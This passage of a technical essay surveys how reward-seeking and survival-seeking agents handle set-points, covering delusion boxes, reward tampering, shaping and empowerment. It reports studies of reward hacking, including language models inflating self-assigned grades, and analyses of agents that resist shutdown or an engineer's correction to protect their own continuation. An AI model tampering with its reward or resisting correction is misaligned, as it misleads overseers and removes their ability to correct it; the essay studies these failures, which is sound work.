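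The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program, and the box runs the program on the observation that comes back from the world. The initial program passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that reports anything the agent chooses. On a robot, the box could be a wire that bypasses the battery gauge.

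| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself an easily predictable sequence |
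| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds its observations rule out | Mostly leaves it alone |

The reward-seeker may not be sure that a box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to that, and let r be the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P, because a working box pays 1. If it doesn't try, it expects r if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't:

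with the box: at least P

without the box: at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and perhaps earlier, since the second line assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. If r, the reward from honest work, is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. An agent that is 70% sure the box exists then expects at least 0.70 from using it and at most 0.65 from leaving it alone. If r is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can become sure enough by exploring, so a higher r only delays the tampering.

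The goal-seeker can need much less certainty. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal, so if reaching the real goal takes ten steps and faking the evidence takes three, it will use the box once P exceeds 1/128.

Fake observations are useless to the knowledge-seeker. An observation it wrote itself would look the same in every world that contains a box, so it can't help the agent tell those worlds apart. The agent might try the box to find out how it works, but constant use would block the real observations it needs to learn more. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the most suitable design for a general artificial intelligence. But it can't replace a homeostatic agent, because it values its battery and temperature only as far as it needs them to keep learning.

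In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove a related result for ordinary reinforcement learning. They assume that the agent can tamper in every state, that tampering always gives the maximum reward of 1, and that honest actions give at most some lower reward r. Tampering is then worth at least 1 − r more than an honest action, whatever the discount factor.

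They also trained two small language models to grade their own work. When the grade served as the reward, the Llama model's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. When an outside score set the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. The other model, Mistral, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

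### An agent that can lose its code

To assume that an agent can tamper in every state is to assume that it never dies. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption by placing the agent's code inside the world, where the environment can read and overwrite it. The agent in effect dies when something replaces its code with a program that no longer pursues its goal.

A survival agent has a utility of 1 at every step where its code matches the original, and 0 otherwise. It generally has no reason to use the delusion box, because telling itself that it is safe does not stop a threat from overwriting its code, and the false message may hide a warning. However, it will use the box in a world that overwrites any agent that does not use it.

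The set-up partly explains why the survival agent doesn't delude itself. The box can alter what the agent sees of the world, but not the record of its code, and the agent's utility is computed from that record. A robot that checked its own condition through a sensor could falsify that sensor's readings too.

The survival agent may also stop exploring. Ring and Orseau imagine a world in which action 1 is safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that it is in this world, it never chooses action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless, or even useful, the agent would never find out.

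An agent that keeps taking risks can make the opposite mistake. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AIXI becomes more confident that its surroundings are safe each time it survives a risk. Only its own death could be evidence to the contrary. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that each step carries a 10% risk of death or no risk. After surviving 20 steps, it will consider the no-risk case about eight times as likely as the other. The divers in section 4 could likewise wrongly grow more confident that hyperventilating was safe with every dive they survived after doing it.

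### When a tamperer acts like a survivor

A reward-seeker with a delusion box can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, but only while its code is intact. Ring and Orseau show that this can make it behave exactly like the survival agent. Their argument covers a special case with these conditions:

- The agent already knows how its world works.
- The only program that can replace its code is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to report zero.
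- The box can change the reward without hiding the rest of what the agent observes, including information about the true reward.

An optimal agent in this position always sets its reward to 1, but if its code has changed, the simpleton is in charge and the reward is 0. The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is how Ring and Orseau define the survival agent's utility. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn about its world to end up behaving the same way, but they do not prove it.

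Tampering does not always undermine survival. A robot that gave itself full reward at every living step would still visit its charger, because a robot with a flat battery collects no reward, but it would need to know its true charge. The goal-seeker and prediction-seeker have more trouble knowing their true state, because they can deceive themselves only by replacing the observations that would warn them of danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then turn on the box.

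If a homeostatic agent's battery gauge feeds both its reward and its plans, falsifying the gauge leaves the agent unsure when to recharge. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that this need for accurate information weakens the incentive to tamper. A separate, accurate gauge for planning helps a tampering agent survive, but it also makes tampering more attractive, because the agent loses less by falsifying the gauge that sets its reward.

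### A tamperer with nothing to live for

Whether the tamperer tries to survive depends on the rewards it expects from staying alive. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent like AIXI that knows its environment treats death as receiving zero reward forever. If its other rewards are zero or more, and it can still expect some positive reward, it avoids certain death. If they are all negative, it seeks death.

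Adding a constant to every reward usually makes no difference to an agent's behaviour, but it can reverse the agent's choice when an action might end its life. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a choice between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2 but a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If both rewards fall by 1, the safe action is worth 0 and the risky one is worth 1/3. The risk of death is unchanged, but always choosing the safe action is now worth no more than dying, which also has a value of 0.

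A tamperer rewarded for reducing its drive is in that position. Suppose the robot from section 1 has 30 units of charge, a set-point of 60 and a discount factor of 0.9. It can rewire its gauge to read 60 permanently, which cuts its drive from 30 to 0 and earns a reward of 30 immediately. Or it can walk 10 steps to the charger, losing 1 unit of charge at each step, and then earn 40 by recharging. After discounting, walking to the charger and recharging is worth only 7.4.

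If the robot rewires its gauge, its battery will be flat about 30 steps later unless it recharges. Its total reward is 30 whether or not it recharges. A robot with an accurate gauge that is off target can still gain reward by removing the error, but the rewired robot already gets all the reward available. Even a tiny penalty for moving would keep it from going to the charger.

The table gives the further reward available to an agent that has fixed its reading at the target, again with a discount factor of 0.9.

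| How the designer writes the reward | Lives for ever | Dies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in drive | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the drive at each step | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in drive, minus 5 for dying | 0 | −5 |
| Fall in drive, plus 1 for each living step | 10 | 0 |

With the rewards in the first two rows, the tamperer is indifferent to death, and it would prefer to die if its false reading might wear off. This is the problem of dying on target from section 2, except that the agent can now be starving, as long as its sensor reads on target.

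A penalty for dying or a bonus for living gives the tamperer a reason to survive, but the reason may be weak. At a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 1 per step would give the robot with the rewired gauge a further 9.6 if its battery lasted 30 steps and 10 if it lived for ever. At a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 26 and 100. A bonus must also be large enough to outweigh the errors the agent expects if it lives on. Suppose an agent at a drive of 0 expects an average drive of 5 if it survives. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of just over 0.05 per step makes survival worthwhile if the agent is rewarded for reducing its drive, but the bonus must exceed 5 if each step's reward is minus the drive.

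Both repairs, the penalty for dying and the constant bonus, leave the agent free to falsify its gauge, and an agent that does so and values its own survival may also resist its owner. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) models this conflict by giving shutdown a value of zero. An optimal agent in that model resists shutdown whenever continuing has a higher value, and rewiring its reward to the maximum makes the value of continuing very high. Martin and colleagues suggest using the same fact in the opposite way, by giving an agent negative rewards so that it will destroy itself if it becomes capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

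The designer should also set the value of death explicitly. AIXI has no built-in concept of death. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as its chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance and having the agent assume the worst rewards that could follow. In their example with rewards of 1 and 2, the worst reward is 1, not 0. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent no longer avoids it.

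### Utility computed on a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes removing the appeal of the delusion box by computing utility in two steps. The agent first uses its record of actions and observations to infer a model of the world, including variables it cannot observe directly. It then computes utility from the model's variables. Since the record includes the agent's own actions, the model can include the fact that the agent turned on the box, so the false observations do not count as changes in the world.

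In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can see a switch that takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it turns on the delusion box, it can no longer see the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

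In the robot's case, the model would contain a variable for the battery's charge, which the robot could estimate from the gauge, the speed of its motors and the time since it last recharged. If it rewires the gauge to read 60 when the charge is 30, its estimate is still about 30 and falling. The error remains 30, so the robot gains nothing by tampering and still has a reason to recharge. It also knows its charge less accurately, which makes its trips harder to plan.

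This works only if the utility function refers to the right variable. The designer has to write the function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must describe the variable, and the agent must match that description to something in the model. Hibbard acknowledges that the description may match nothing, but it could also match the wrong thing. If the gauge was accurate throughout training, the battery charge and the gauge reading always had the same value, so the agent may have matched the description of the charge to the reading.

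In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give an example of a utility function that depends on the state of the world but still rewards tampering, because the state includes the sensor's output. They prove that the incentive to tamper disappears if the utility depends only on the rest of the state.

Hibbard's method also needs a good model. Hibbard (2013) replies in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. A theorem by Richens and Everitt, presented in *Math for AI safety* (2026), offers some support. Under certain conditions, anyone who knows what an agent is trying to achieve can use how it adapts to changes to recover an approximate causal model of the relevant parts of its world. The closer the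 agent is to optimal, the more accurate the model. A very capable robot should therefore have learned how its battery works, though its designer may still struggle to find the variable for charge inside a neural network.

Hibbard demonstrates his method with two examples but does not prove that it works for agents in general. The agents in both examples avoid the box because they need information. Hibbard notes that in a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself.

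### Removing the incentive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The robot's reward function includes the set-point and takes the gauge reading as input. A robot with 20 units of charge could bring its error to zero by lowering its set-point from 60 to 20 or by making the gauge read 60. These two kinds of tampering need different remedies.

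Everitt and colleagues protect the set-point with an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent evaluates every future it considers with its current reward function, even if the function would be different by then. A robot whose set-point is 60 then counts a future with 20 units of charge as an error of 40, whatever its set-point would be at that time, so lowering the set-point no longer looks like an improvement.

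In one version of this design, the agent takes into account that a new set-point would change its later behaviour, so it tries to keep the old one. This would protect it from some kinds of tolerance drift. A rat that worked this way might refuse cocaine if it could foresee that the drug would raise its set-point. But a robot designed this way might also resist an engineer who wanted to correct a bad set-point. In the other version, the agent plans as if its set-point will never change, so it has no reason to resist the engineer or to prevent harmful drift.

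Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption would be false if, for example, people could read the robot's set-point and treated the robot differently as a result.

Neither version prevents the robot from falsifying its gauge. Everitt and colleagues give two remedies for that:

- *Rewards based on history.* The reward function sees everything the agent has done and observed, so it can withhold reward after the agent rewires the gauge. Such a function exists for any task that some fixed policy can reliably perform. But the simplest version rewards only that policy, and a designer who already knew the policy could program it directly.
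- *Rewards based on beliefs.* This develops Hibbard's idea. The reward function receives the agent's estimate of the charge instead of the gauge reading. The agent must not profit from corrupting its estimate, so it evaluates the future with its current way of forming beliefs. The reward function must also interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal the true charge.

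Everitt and Hutter's earlier design forbids suspicious actions instead. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about which states are valuable. Before acting, it estimates the probabilities of the rewards it would observe and of the rewards that would match the resulting state's value, and it rejects the action if the two sets of probabilities differ. Jamming a battery gauge at its best value fails this test because it makes a high reward certain when the battery's state does not justify one. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state with its sensor jammed at the highest reward, while the restricted agent could usually choose only states with accurate sensors. The theory so far covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and a few kinds of tampering can pass the test.

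*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) removes the incentive during training. It considers an agent that cares for someone else and scores it by that recipient's actual state, so a falsified report or a hidden observation earns no credit. A theorem gives the share of the score that can safely be based on reports. The equivalent for the robot would be to score it during training with a voltmeter it cannot reach. The paper leaves open whether large models form the internal description of the recipient's needs that the method requires.

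An agent may still tamper even if its design removes the incentive to do so. Metoyer's agents kept pressing their button although finishing the task would have earned more reward. Everitt and colleagues also say that their designs do not specify which reward to choose. A robot with an accurate gauge, a fixed set-point of 60 units and exactly 60 units of charge still has no set-point error when it is 80 steps from its charger.

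## Agents trained to survive rather than to stay on target

A designer can train the agent to stay alive instead of training it to hold a set-point and then protecting the gauge and the set-point. Naoto Yoshida, a researcher at Kyoto University, has built agents this way, and they learn to survive in simulation. But someone still has to tell the agent what makes survival likely, and in one of Yoshida's experiments that information amounts to a squared set-point error.

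### The probability of surviving as the goal

In *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, Yoshida (2018) starts from Ashby's homeostats, machines meant to stabilise their essential variables in almost any surroundings. The homeostats searched for good settings at random, so they could not cope with larger problems. Yoshida instead uses reinforcement learning to train agents on a new objective, the probability of surviving many steps in a row. With a single reward derived from this objective, the agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable, even when they perceived their environment through images.

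Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, works through the same objective in a smaller setting. If an agent in state s survives the next step with probability p(s), its reward is

r = log p(s)

The reward is zero when survival is certain, −0.69 when the chance of survival is 50% and −3 when it is 5%. As in section 2, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the chance of surviving a whole path. When outcomes are random, the expected total reward is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the chance of survival.

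Yoshida tested the reward in a 3 × 3 grid containing two objects, one food and one poison. The agent did not know at first which was which. Its battery started each run at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and drained by 1% per step, and each piece of food added 5. Eating poison halved the chance of surviving. Otherwise that chance depended only on the battery level E:

p = exp(−(E − 60)²/1000)

Agents that acted at random typically died within 25 steps. The trained agents lived longer, kept their battery levels near 60 and, in a typical test run, ate no poison. They had received no reward for eating itself, so they must have learned how food affected their chances of survival.

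The logarithm of this survival curve is −(E − 60)²/1000, so apart from the poison, the agent was minimising its squared distance from a set-point of 60. Its objective was consequence-based in name, but the consequences came from a formula that Yoshida chose. Under that formula, the agent has a 20% chance of surviving the next step with a fully charged battery and a 41% chance with its battery at 30, which would be odd for most real robots.

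If the grid had allowed it, the agent could also have earned the maximum reward by making its gauge read 60. Yoshida assumes that the agent knows its survival probabilities, and suggests that it senses its body without losing information because the sensing happens inside the body. The divers and the rats given saccharin in section 4 are counterexamples to that suggestion.

Another difference is that the derivation sums rewards over a fixed number of steps, while the experiment ended each run at death. Since no reward is above zero, an early death spares the agent future penalties, as it did for the glucose controllers in section 2. Ending runs at death seems to have done no harm in the grid, probably because an agent that stays near 60 has almost no penalties to avoid.

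### Why later agents went back to the drive

Yoshida's later work mostly uses drive reduction. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) trained simulated bodies to control their own movements and compared several rewards from earlier studies. Rewards based on the change in drive from one step to the next performed best. A 2025 review that Yoshida wrote with Sprekeler and Gutkin still defines reward as a reduction in drive, with survival as the purpose.

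This does not make drive reduction the better goal, because section 2's formula implies that, on an endless path, a penalty of −D per step and a reward for each fall in D favour exactly the same policies. If one trains better, it must be because its feedback leads the learner to those policies faster. An agent can learn at once from a fall in drive that its last action helped, while a penalty of −D mostly reflects how high the drive already was.

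So a reward can train an agent well and still be a poor definition of success. This is clearest when the agent has several ways to reach its target.

### Three ways to bring an error to zero

Suppose a robot's battery is slightly low, giving it a set-point error of 0.2. It has three options:

- *Cheat.* It falsifies its gauge, or lowers its set-point to match the battery. The error vanishes, and the battery runs flat after 10 steps.
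- *Charge fast.* It reaches the target at once but strains its parts, and from then on has a 2% chance of breaking down at each step.
- *Charge slowly.* The error stays at 0.2 for five more steps, and the chance of breaking down is 0.1% per step.

A designer could score each option by its discounted error, or by its expected discounted lifetime, which counts 1 for the present step, γ for the next if the robot is still working, and so on. With a risk q of breaking down per step, the lifetime score is

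1 + γ(1 − q) + γ²(1 − q)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

| Option | Discounted error (γ = 0.99) | Discounted lifetime (γ = 0.99) | Discounted lifetime (γ = 0.5) | Average lifetime in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | 0 | 9.6 | 1.99805 | 10 |
| Charge fast | 0 | 33.6 | 1.96078 | 50 |
| Charge slowly | 0.98 | 91.0 | 1.99800 | 1,000 |

Cheating and fast charging both score perfectly on discounted error, and slow charging scores worst. The lifetime score reverses this order. Falsifying the gauge or lowering the target doesn't improve the lifetime score, because neither makes the robot last longer, and fast charging reduces it by causing breakdowns later.

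But the lifetime score works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. At γ = 0.5, slow charging scores less than 2% higher than fast charging, and a bonus of 0.05 for being fully charged at the next step would reverse the choice. Cheating scores slightly higher than slow charging. Everything after the tenth step carries a thousandth of the total weight, so a guaranteed breakdown at that point lowers the score slightly less than a 0.1% risk of breakdown at every step does.

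Even with γ = 0.99, the slow charger scores only 2.7 times as high as the fast one, although it lasts 20 times as long on average.

### The drive as a hint

The drive can guide such an agent without becoming its goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. These rewards often change what the agent learns to do. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on the paper, of the same title, cite a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

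Ng and colleagues avoid this by giving every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. A cyclist that rides towards the goal and back again then loses what it gained. The paper proves that a shaping reward of this form never changes which policies are best. It is also the only form that guarantees this when the designer knows nothing more about the environment.

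To use the drive as a hint for a survival agent, set the potential to −D. The extra reward for moving from internal state h to h′ is then

D(h) − γD(h′)

Along any path, the discounted total is

(D₀ − γD₁) + γ(D₁ − γD₂) + γ²(D₂ − γD₃) + …

The drive terms between the first and the last now cancel. If the agent dies on reaching step k, D₀ − γᵏDₖ remains, and the designer removes the second term by setting the drive at death to zero. If the agent never dies, that term shrinks to zero as long as the drive stays bounded. Every possible life therefore earns the same extra reward, D₀, so only the reward for surviving can make one policy better than another.

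In the charging example, the hint adds 0.2 to all three lifetime scores, so their order does not change. A robot that falsifies its gauge gets the 0.2 immediately, while one that charges slowly gets small amounts along the way and most of it five steps later.

This holds even though the agent can alter the sensor from which the program reads D. The total depends on the first reading, taken before the agent acts, and a later false reading only changes when the agent receives the rest of the reward. The robot therefore no longer gains anything by falsifying its gauge, although a false reading can still kill it. The same cancellation protects against a moving set-point, provided that the program uses the same value for a step's drive in the rewards for arriving and leaving.

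Keramati and Gutkin's reward looks almost identical, but it lacks the γ. It equals the shaping reward minus a small charge:

D(h) − D(h′) = [D(h) − γD(h′)] − (1 − γ)D(h′)

At γ = 0.99, the penalty at each step is 1% of the new drive. This penalty is the only reason the agent favors staying near its set-points. Without it, the drive would only provide guidance, and all policies would be equally good for an agent with no other reward.

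### When good guidance fails

Shaping does not change which policy is best, but the agent still has to find that policy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. The drive therefore works like a first guess that experience can overwrite. The agent needs much less experience if the guess is good and more if it is bad.

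Klassen points out that the best guess would be the true value of each state. For a survival agent, that value is the agent's expected discounted lifetime. A potential for the robot in section 1 should therefore depend on its distance from the charger as well as its charge.

If the drive is set to zero at death, a robot that breaks down at a drive of 30 receives an extra reward of 30 on its last step. It gains nothing overall, because living at a drive of 30 forever would have brought the same total in small amounts. But a learner that has not yet learned how much reward a longer life would bring may discover the large final reward first. Keeping the drive small relative to the reward for surviving would reduce this danger.

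According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid running, earlier reports of faster learning with potential-based shaping came mostly from grid worlds and other simple systems. Most successes in robotics have used more direct shaping rewards, which are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Engineers may accept that risk because they can see a robot running in circles and change the reward, but they would find it harder to notice an agent that looks healthy while slowly wearing itself out.

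Learning can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the reward. In Yoshida (2025), *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, agents chose at each step between resting and looking for food in one of three places. Food was in only one of them and moved about once every hundred steps. Looking in the right place brought a meal 90% of the time. Energy fell by 0.05 per step and rose by 0.12 with each meal, and an agent died if its energy strayed 1 unit from the set-point.

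To break even, an agent had to eat on 42% of steps, but one that searched the three places at random would eat on only 30%. Agents that sensed only their current energy did not survive long unless the food happened to stay where they usually looked. Agents that also received their last action did much better, because they could connect a rise in energy with the place they had just searched. An agent that received its last reward as well soon reached the 2,000-step limit. All of these agents learned from the same drive-reduction reward. Metoyer's agents in section 3 failed in a similar way, although their reward favoured finishing the task.

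### When a poor state weakens the agent

Another way to make consequences count is to let the agent's internal state affect what it can do. A cold lizard moves slowly, so its temperature affects how well it catches food and escapes predators, whatever its set-point. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, call an agent vulnerable if a poor internal state makes it harder for the agent to regulate that state.

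Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, gave a neural network a simple form of this dependence. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits could change its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. After every 100 images, the network could accept or refuse the effect of the current digit. It tried both options on a copy of itself and accepted the change if the copy then classified recent images more accurately.

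The learning rate had no set-point. The network evaluated each value by its effect on accuracy, so the objective was consequence-based. Man and colleagues then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every picture of a nine counted as a zero.

Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating network, and the gap stayed small up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate varied at random, performed poorly and erratically. When stable and unstable periods alternated, the self-regulating network quickly raised its learning rate in the unstable periods but was slow to lower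 it afterwards, which may have reduced its accuracy in the stable ones.

The experiment supports judging an internal state by its effects, because the best learning rate depended on how fast the world was changing, and a fixed target would have been wrong much of the time. It is weaker evidence that vulnerability itself helps. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate, such as Adam. Also, in the paper's pseudocode, the label the network predicts determines the effect it receives, even when that label is wrong. If it mistakes a 2 for a 7, its learning rate can rise as though the digit were a 7. The network is therefore never exposed to the kind of unexpected effect that makes it dangerous to mistake poison for food.

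Yoshida and Man simulated a harsher kind of vulnerability in a field where two agents search for food. Each agent's energy has a set-point of 0 and falls by 0.001 per step. Below −0.7 an agent cannot move, and below −1 it dies. Accidents occasionally drop an agent's energy to −0.7, leaving it about 300 steps to live unless its partner feeds it.

The drive changes little when the agent crosses the threshold. In the grid version of the task, the drive is the squared error, so a fall from −0.69 to −0.71 raises it only from 0.476 to 0.504, but that fall leaves the agent helpless and unable to feed itself. An agent that looks far enough ahead will still avoid the threshold, because helplessness leads to a growing error later. An agent that mainly considers the next few steps will have little incentive to hurry.

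### Impairment and the need for a further aim

Losing the ability to move matters to an agent only if moving could bring it something it values. An agent in the field normally needs to move to reduce its drive, but if it had fixed its reading at the set-point, like the tamperer in section 7, paralysis would take away nothing it values. Vulnerability would then make tampering more likely to kill the agent without giving the agent any more reason to avoid it.

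Man and colleagues' network avoids this problem because it has a further aim. It scores each change to its learning rate by how accurately it then classifies images, and it classifies them badly if its learning is impaired. Without this score, it would have no basis for choosing one learning rate over another. Man and colleagues write that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game", but their experiment also rewards accuracy.

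*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes making an agent's ability to affect its future the aim. It measures this ability as empowerment, which is roughly how much influence the agent's actions have over what happens later. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach eight different states has 3 bits of empowerment, and one that has broken down has none, because everything it tries leaves it in the same state.

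An agent that maximises empowerment would avoid injury as well as death, since a damaged motor or a flat battery narrows its options. Over a long enough horizon, it would also prefer having 30 units of charge near the charger to having 60 units too far away to reach it. Over five steps it might not, because it could still move freely in either position. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions, so the choice of horizon matters as much as it did in the charging example.

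Tampering could also return. If the program measures the agent's influence over its observations rather than over the world, the delusion box from section 7 would give the agent high empowerment, because it lets the agent produce any observation it likes. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a framework but do not test it. They cite simulations of a related objective, in which agents explored freely when well fed and went straight to food when their energy was low.

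### Death as a lesson

An agent learns little from a reward for surviving until a death occurs. A robot that charges fast usually gets through dozens of steps without trouble, then breaks down and can't learn from the breakdown. Yoshida's agents could learn from dying because the program started a new run after each death and they kept what they had learned, over at least thousands of runs. Christov-Moore and colleagues stress that a terminal state followed by a reset is not death in the sense that matters to a living thing, which cannot start again.

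One reply is that some individuals can learn from the deaths of others. If 100 robots charge fast for 50 steps, about 64 will break down, but if they charge slowly, only about 5 will. Robots that shared their records would quickly discover this difference, much as the trials in section 6 revealed harms that no single doctor could see. Natural selection does something similar over generations (section 1).

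Another response is to warn the agent before it dies. Yoshida does this by replacing the sharp boundary between life and death with a survival probability that falls gradually, so the agent loses reward for being in a dangerous state even if it survives. Shaping the reward with the drive does something similar. Both methods require knowing in advance which states are dangerous.

### Survival estimates as proxies

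That prior knowledge can be wrong, so an agent that maximises its estimated chance of survival is still pursuing a proxy. Searching through many options makes this worse, because the agent will tend to pick those whose dangers it has underestimated.

A Goodhart effect can occur even when the quantity being estimated is survival itself. Suppose the robot tries 100 new ways of charging, 50 times each, and each has a true breakdown risk of 2% per use. By luck, about 36 of them will cause no breakdowns. If the robot treats the observed breakdown rates as the true risks, these 36 will look safer than slow charging, which has a known risk of 0.1%, and the robot will switch to a method that is 20 times as dangerous.

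The robot could protect itself by assuming the worst plausible risk. Fifty trials without a breakdown are compatible with a risk of up to about 6% per trial, at the usual 95% confidence level, so the robot would keep charging slowly.

A designer can also test a survival estimate against actual deaths, which isn't possible with a set-point error alone. If robots with a predicted breakdown risk of 0.1% per step break down on 2% of steps, the prediction is wrong and the designer can correct it. Yoshida's derivation also allows the survival probability to depend on the whole state of the world or on the agent's latest action, so it could account for a distant charger or a risky way of charging. The derivation allows it to depend on the agent's observations instead, but then the agent may be able to raise the probability by falsifying them.

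### Caution that leaves no room for anything else

An agent that values only its own survival may never do anything useful. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% risk of breaking down per step while docked and a 0.5% risk while working. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its expected discounted lifetime is 91 steps if it stays docked and 66.9 if it works, so a robot rewarded only for surviving would stay docked. If it receives a reward of 1 for each step it survives, it would work only if working added more than 0.36 per step.

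The designer could instead reward the work alone. A robot that earns 1 for each step of work and nothing in its dock has a reason to leave the dock and a reason to stay in working order, because a broken robot earns nothing. It will take the safer of two equally useful jobs, but it will also take a more dangerous job if the reward is high enough. A job with a 2% risk and twice the reward scores 67.1, slightly more than the safer job's 66.9, although the robot would last only a quarter as long. Whether this is a fault depends on what the robot's owner wants.

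Excessive caution can also stop an agent from learning, as it did for the theoretical survival agent in section 7, which never tried a dangerous action again. By contrast, Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, suggest that trying to avoid death could lead an agent to explore. They treat avoiding death as the most fundamental goal of living things, and expect that an agent with this goal, a memory and suitable senses would explore of its own accord because it has to find food and escape danger. They did not test this, but Yoshida's later experiment with three feeding places gives it some support, since the successful agents learned to search again after the food had moved. However, a wrong guess in that experiment used up only a little energy, and an agent that could die from one wrong guess might reasonably stay where it was.

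Christov-Moore and colleagues think that an agent that tries to preserve its future options should avoid drastic, irreversible acts, even for a large reward, and that this caution could make powerful AI systems safer. The argument works best for acts that would also close off the agent's own options. An act that irreversibly harms other people may leave the agent with as many options as before, or more.

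### Survival in the service of something else

For living things, survival is itself a proxy, because evolution favours it only as far as it helps their genes to spread. A salmon that stayed in the ocean instead of swimming upriver to spawn might live longer, but it would leave no descendants. The rewards that evolve may therefore differ from both survival and reproduction.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) separated fitness from reward, which designers often treat as the same quantity. Fitness is how well an agent's life went by an outside standard, and reward is what the agent learns from. The researchers searched for the reward function that gave a learning agent the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

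Singh and colleagues placed an agent in a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners and measured its fitness by the amount of food it ate. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. They tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a value to being hungry or full with the boxes in various positions. Some copied the fitness measure by rewarding only eating.

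The best reward function did better than all of those. It gave its highest rewards for being full, but it also gave a hungry agent a higher reward when it had just opened a box. Agents with this reward learned to run back and forth between the boxes, eating from both. Agents with the best eating-only reward usually stayed beside one box and waited for it to close, which took ten steps on average, longer than walking to the other box. The best reward function also did better when the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, because its agents played with the empty boxes and already knew what to do when the food arrived.

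Rewarding the true goal was therefore not the best way to achieve it. An agent with unlimited time to learn might have reached the same behaviour from a reward for food alone, but these agents had one short life each. For the same reason, agents rewarded for survival may survive less well than agents with a carefully chosen drive, which is an argument for set-points. Hunger, thirst and a taste for sweetness may have evolved because an animal learns faster from them than it could from the rare event of dying.

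The experiment also shows a limit to the argument, which is that rewarding agents for opening boxes helped only in the right proportion. Some of the 54,000 reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, and those agents ate less because they did not stop to take the food. Singh and colleagues found the right proportion by measuring fitness in environments like those where the agents would live. A designer who cannot measure fitness, or who moves the agent somewhere new, cannot check the proportion this way.

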